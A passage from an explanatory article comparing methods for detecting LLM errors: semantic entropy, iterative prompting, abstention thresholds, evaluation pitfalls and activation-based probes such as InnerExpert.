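Another possible cause is that the test depends heavily on the model's probabilities, which in this study had little to do with correctness. Semantic entropy did almost as well when the researchers weighted all five programs equally instead of by probability, with a correlation of −0.51 on easy problems. The format of the second prompt may also have contributed. It consisted of the problem followed by a finished program, and a model that simply continues text might not treat this as a request for another solution.

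The comparison is also flawed because the paper's entropy formula adds up −log p over the classes without weighting each term by p, so rare programs raise the score sharply. In one example, three programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The paper gives an uncertainty of 7.4, but the ordinary entropy is 0.005 nats. It also gives a mutual information of 2.18, which is impossible with three classes because the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. If the experiments used the same arithmetic, the correlations apply to these scores and may not hold for the standard ones.

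### What a threshold does

Correlations and AUROC measure how well a score ranks questions, but a system that abstains needs a cutoff. This invented example shows the trade-off in choosing one. A model answers 1,000 questions that each have one right answer, and it gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The questions' iterative prompting scores, in nats, are as follows.

| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
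|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 90 |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 90 | 40 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 60 | 80 |
| Above 0.4 | 30 | 90 |

The system abstains when the score is above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless refusals | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0 | 300 | 0 | 30% |
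| 0.4 | 90 | 210 | 30 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 170 | 130 | 90 | 18% |
| 0 | 210 | 90 | 180 | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 catches 40 more errors but also flags 90 more correct answers. The remaining 610 questions all score 0, so no threshold can separate them, and the system must answer all of them or none. A hospital that required an error rate below 10% could not use this score, although its AUROC is a respectable 0.76.

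*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of floor in practice. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a substantial share of questions had a semantic entropy near zero, including some the model answered wrongly. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused nearly every question. When the researchers set a threshold to meet a strict error target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. The iterative prompting score can't exceed semantic entropy, so any wrong answer with zero entropy also passes the iterative prompting test.

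Sharma and David tried abstention only with their entropy scores. They counted a program as correct if it passed at least 90% of its tests. Their best version made the right decision 81.2% of the time. Almost all its mistakes were refusals of correct programs, and it accepted wrong ones only 0.01% of the time. Developers might accept this tradeoff for software, where a bad program can do damage and a person can write a replacement. There is no comparable result for iterative prompting.

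### Thresholds on new data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty estimation methods carry over to new questions. They used 500 questions to set thresholds that should catch a given share of wrong answers, such as 80%, and then measured the share actually caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They averaged the difference between the target and the actual share over every target from 0% to 100%.

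For semantic entropy on Llama 3 8B, the average miss was 3.5 percentage points when the 500 questions also came from TriviaQA. It rose to 6.5 points with thresholds from Natural Questions and 7.3 points with thresholds from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was still one of the most stable methods. Most of the others missed by more than 10 points in at least one setting, and one that uses the model's internal activations missed by 29.5 points with thresholds from GSM8K.

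Iterative prompting was not among the 19 methods tested. Its thresholds are probably less stable than those of semantic entropy, because its score also depends on how readily the model follows a suggestion. The same study found that an instruction to answer confidently and avoid hesitation made many uncertainty scores less accurate, while typing errors and earlier conversation mostly had little effect. A company that adds such an instruction to its chatbot would need to reset its threshold.

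### How the evaluations can mislead

TriviaQA cannot show the test's intended advantage, and it covers only one kind of task. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) used a simple entropy score to predict errors on multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the score's AUROC was 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. For the much larger Qwen 72B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.73. The score generally worked better on questions that needed little reasoning, so good results on trivia may not carry over to problems that a model has to work through.

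Someone also has to decide which answers are correct. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers use software that compares an answer's words with a reference answer, or ask another language model to judge. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that these approaches often disagree. They also derive the effect of random mistakes. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong at random, the measured AUROC becomes

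AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. Random mistakes pull all methods towards 0.5 but leave their order unchanged. Systematic mistakes can change the order. For example, a word-matching program might reject long but correct answers, which would make any score that rises with answer length look better than it is.

To see how much this matters, Ielanskyi and colleagues judged correctness for each method in whichever way gave that method its best result. As a reference, they averaged the results from several judge models.

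| Method | Share of comparisons in the top three, reference | Share in the top three, most flattering choice |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is, per token, according to the model that generated it. Even the length of the answer, which does not directly measure knowledge, could look like one of the best detectors more than half the time.

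With a single judge model, the measured AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used one judge, the small Gemma 2 2B, for their main correctness labels. Their gap of about 0.03 between iterative prompting and semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B is therefore too small to show which is better, although some of the noise cancels because both methods are evaluated against the same labels. The gap of more than 0.25 on the two models where the test failed is much too large to be explained by judge noise.

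### Detectors that read the model's internal state

Using a probe trained on activations that the model computes anyway takes much less computation than the test's two rounds of prompts. Phillips and colleagues trained one that predicts from the question alone whether the model's answer will be correct, so it requires no additional samples. The table compares its AUROC on TriviaQA with that of semantic entropy.

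| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Neither method was consistently better, but they made partly different mistakes. The probe assigned different scores to many questions on which Qwen3 had zero entropy, often giving the wrong answers a higher risk. Combining the two methods generally detected errors better than either one alone and lowered the error rate that a system could reach by abstaining.

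*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) tested a more elaborate detector on newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The detector, InnerExpert, uses signals such as how evenly the router spreads its choices and how much the chosen subnetworks agree. The researchers trained it on questions about recent news and used another language model to label the errors. The table shows the average AUROC on five datasets. SelfCheckGPT checks whether other sampled answers support the original one. Semantic entropy used five samples.

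| Method | Gemma 4 26B | OLMoE 7B |
|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Semantic Energy | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Semantic Energy uses the model's raw token scores to catch repeated wrong answers that semantic entropy misses. It did well on OLMoE but no better than guessing on Gemma 4, so it isn't a dependable fix for confident errors.

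InnerExpert outperformed semantic entropy even on the three datasets without supporting passages, averaging 0.89 to semantic entropy's 0.55 on Gemma 4. In the other two datasets, the models answered each question once with a passage and once without. InnerExpert could have gained an unfair advantage on those two by learning to recognise whether a passage was present, but this doesn't account for its lead.

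InnerExpert about triples the compute needed to generate an answer, mostly because the software has to extract the signals. Simpler internal measures add less than 10% but are less accurate. The methods that draw five samples used the most compute in the comparison, and iterative prompting adds a second round of prompts to the sampling. Fonseca and colleagues didn't test iterative prompting, so its accuracy on Gemma 4 is unknown. It would have to do far better than semantic entropy to justify the extra compute, and on questions with one right answer it has usually done slightly worse.

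Internal detectors need labelled examples for training, and a detector for one model doesn't work on another without retraining. They are also less accurate when the model has the relevant facts but uses them badly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that combined two facts about scientists. The model could recall each fact separately but might still get the combined question wrong. On these questions, the best internal detector had an AUROC of 0.73, semantic entropy had 0.52, and a method that compared the answers with the scientists' full profiles had 0.93. When a reliable source is available, checking the answer against it can be much more accurate than measuring the model's uncertainty.

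### Which models allow the test

Testers can get the token probabilities that the test needs from all the open models in these comparisons, including Gemma 4, OLMoE, Qwen3 and the Llama models. The same access lets them use internal detectors, so for these models iterative prompting has to compete with methods that need less compute.

Commercial services that run models on their own computers differ in whether they provide token probabilities. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) notes that some do, but it uses measures that need only repeated answers, such as how often the most common answer appears. The test also needs probabilities for answers that the tester supplies, which a service may not provide even if it provides them for the text its model writes.
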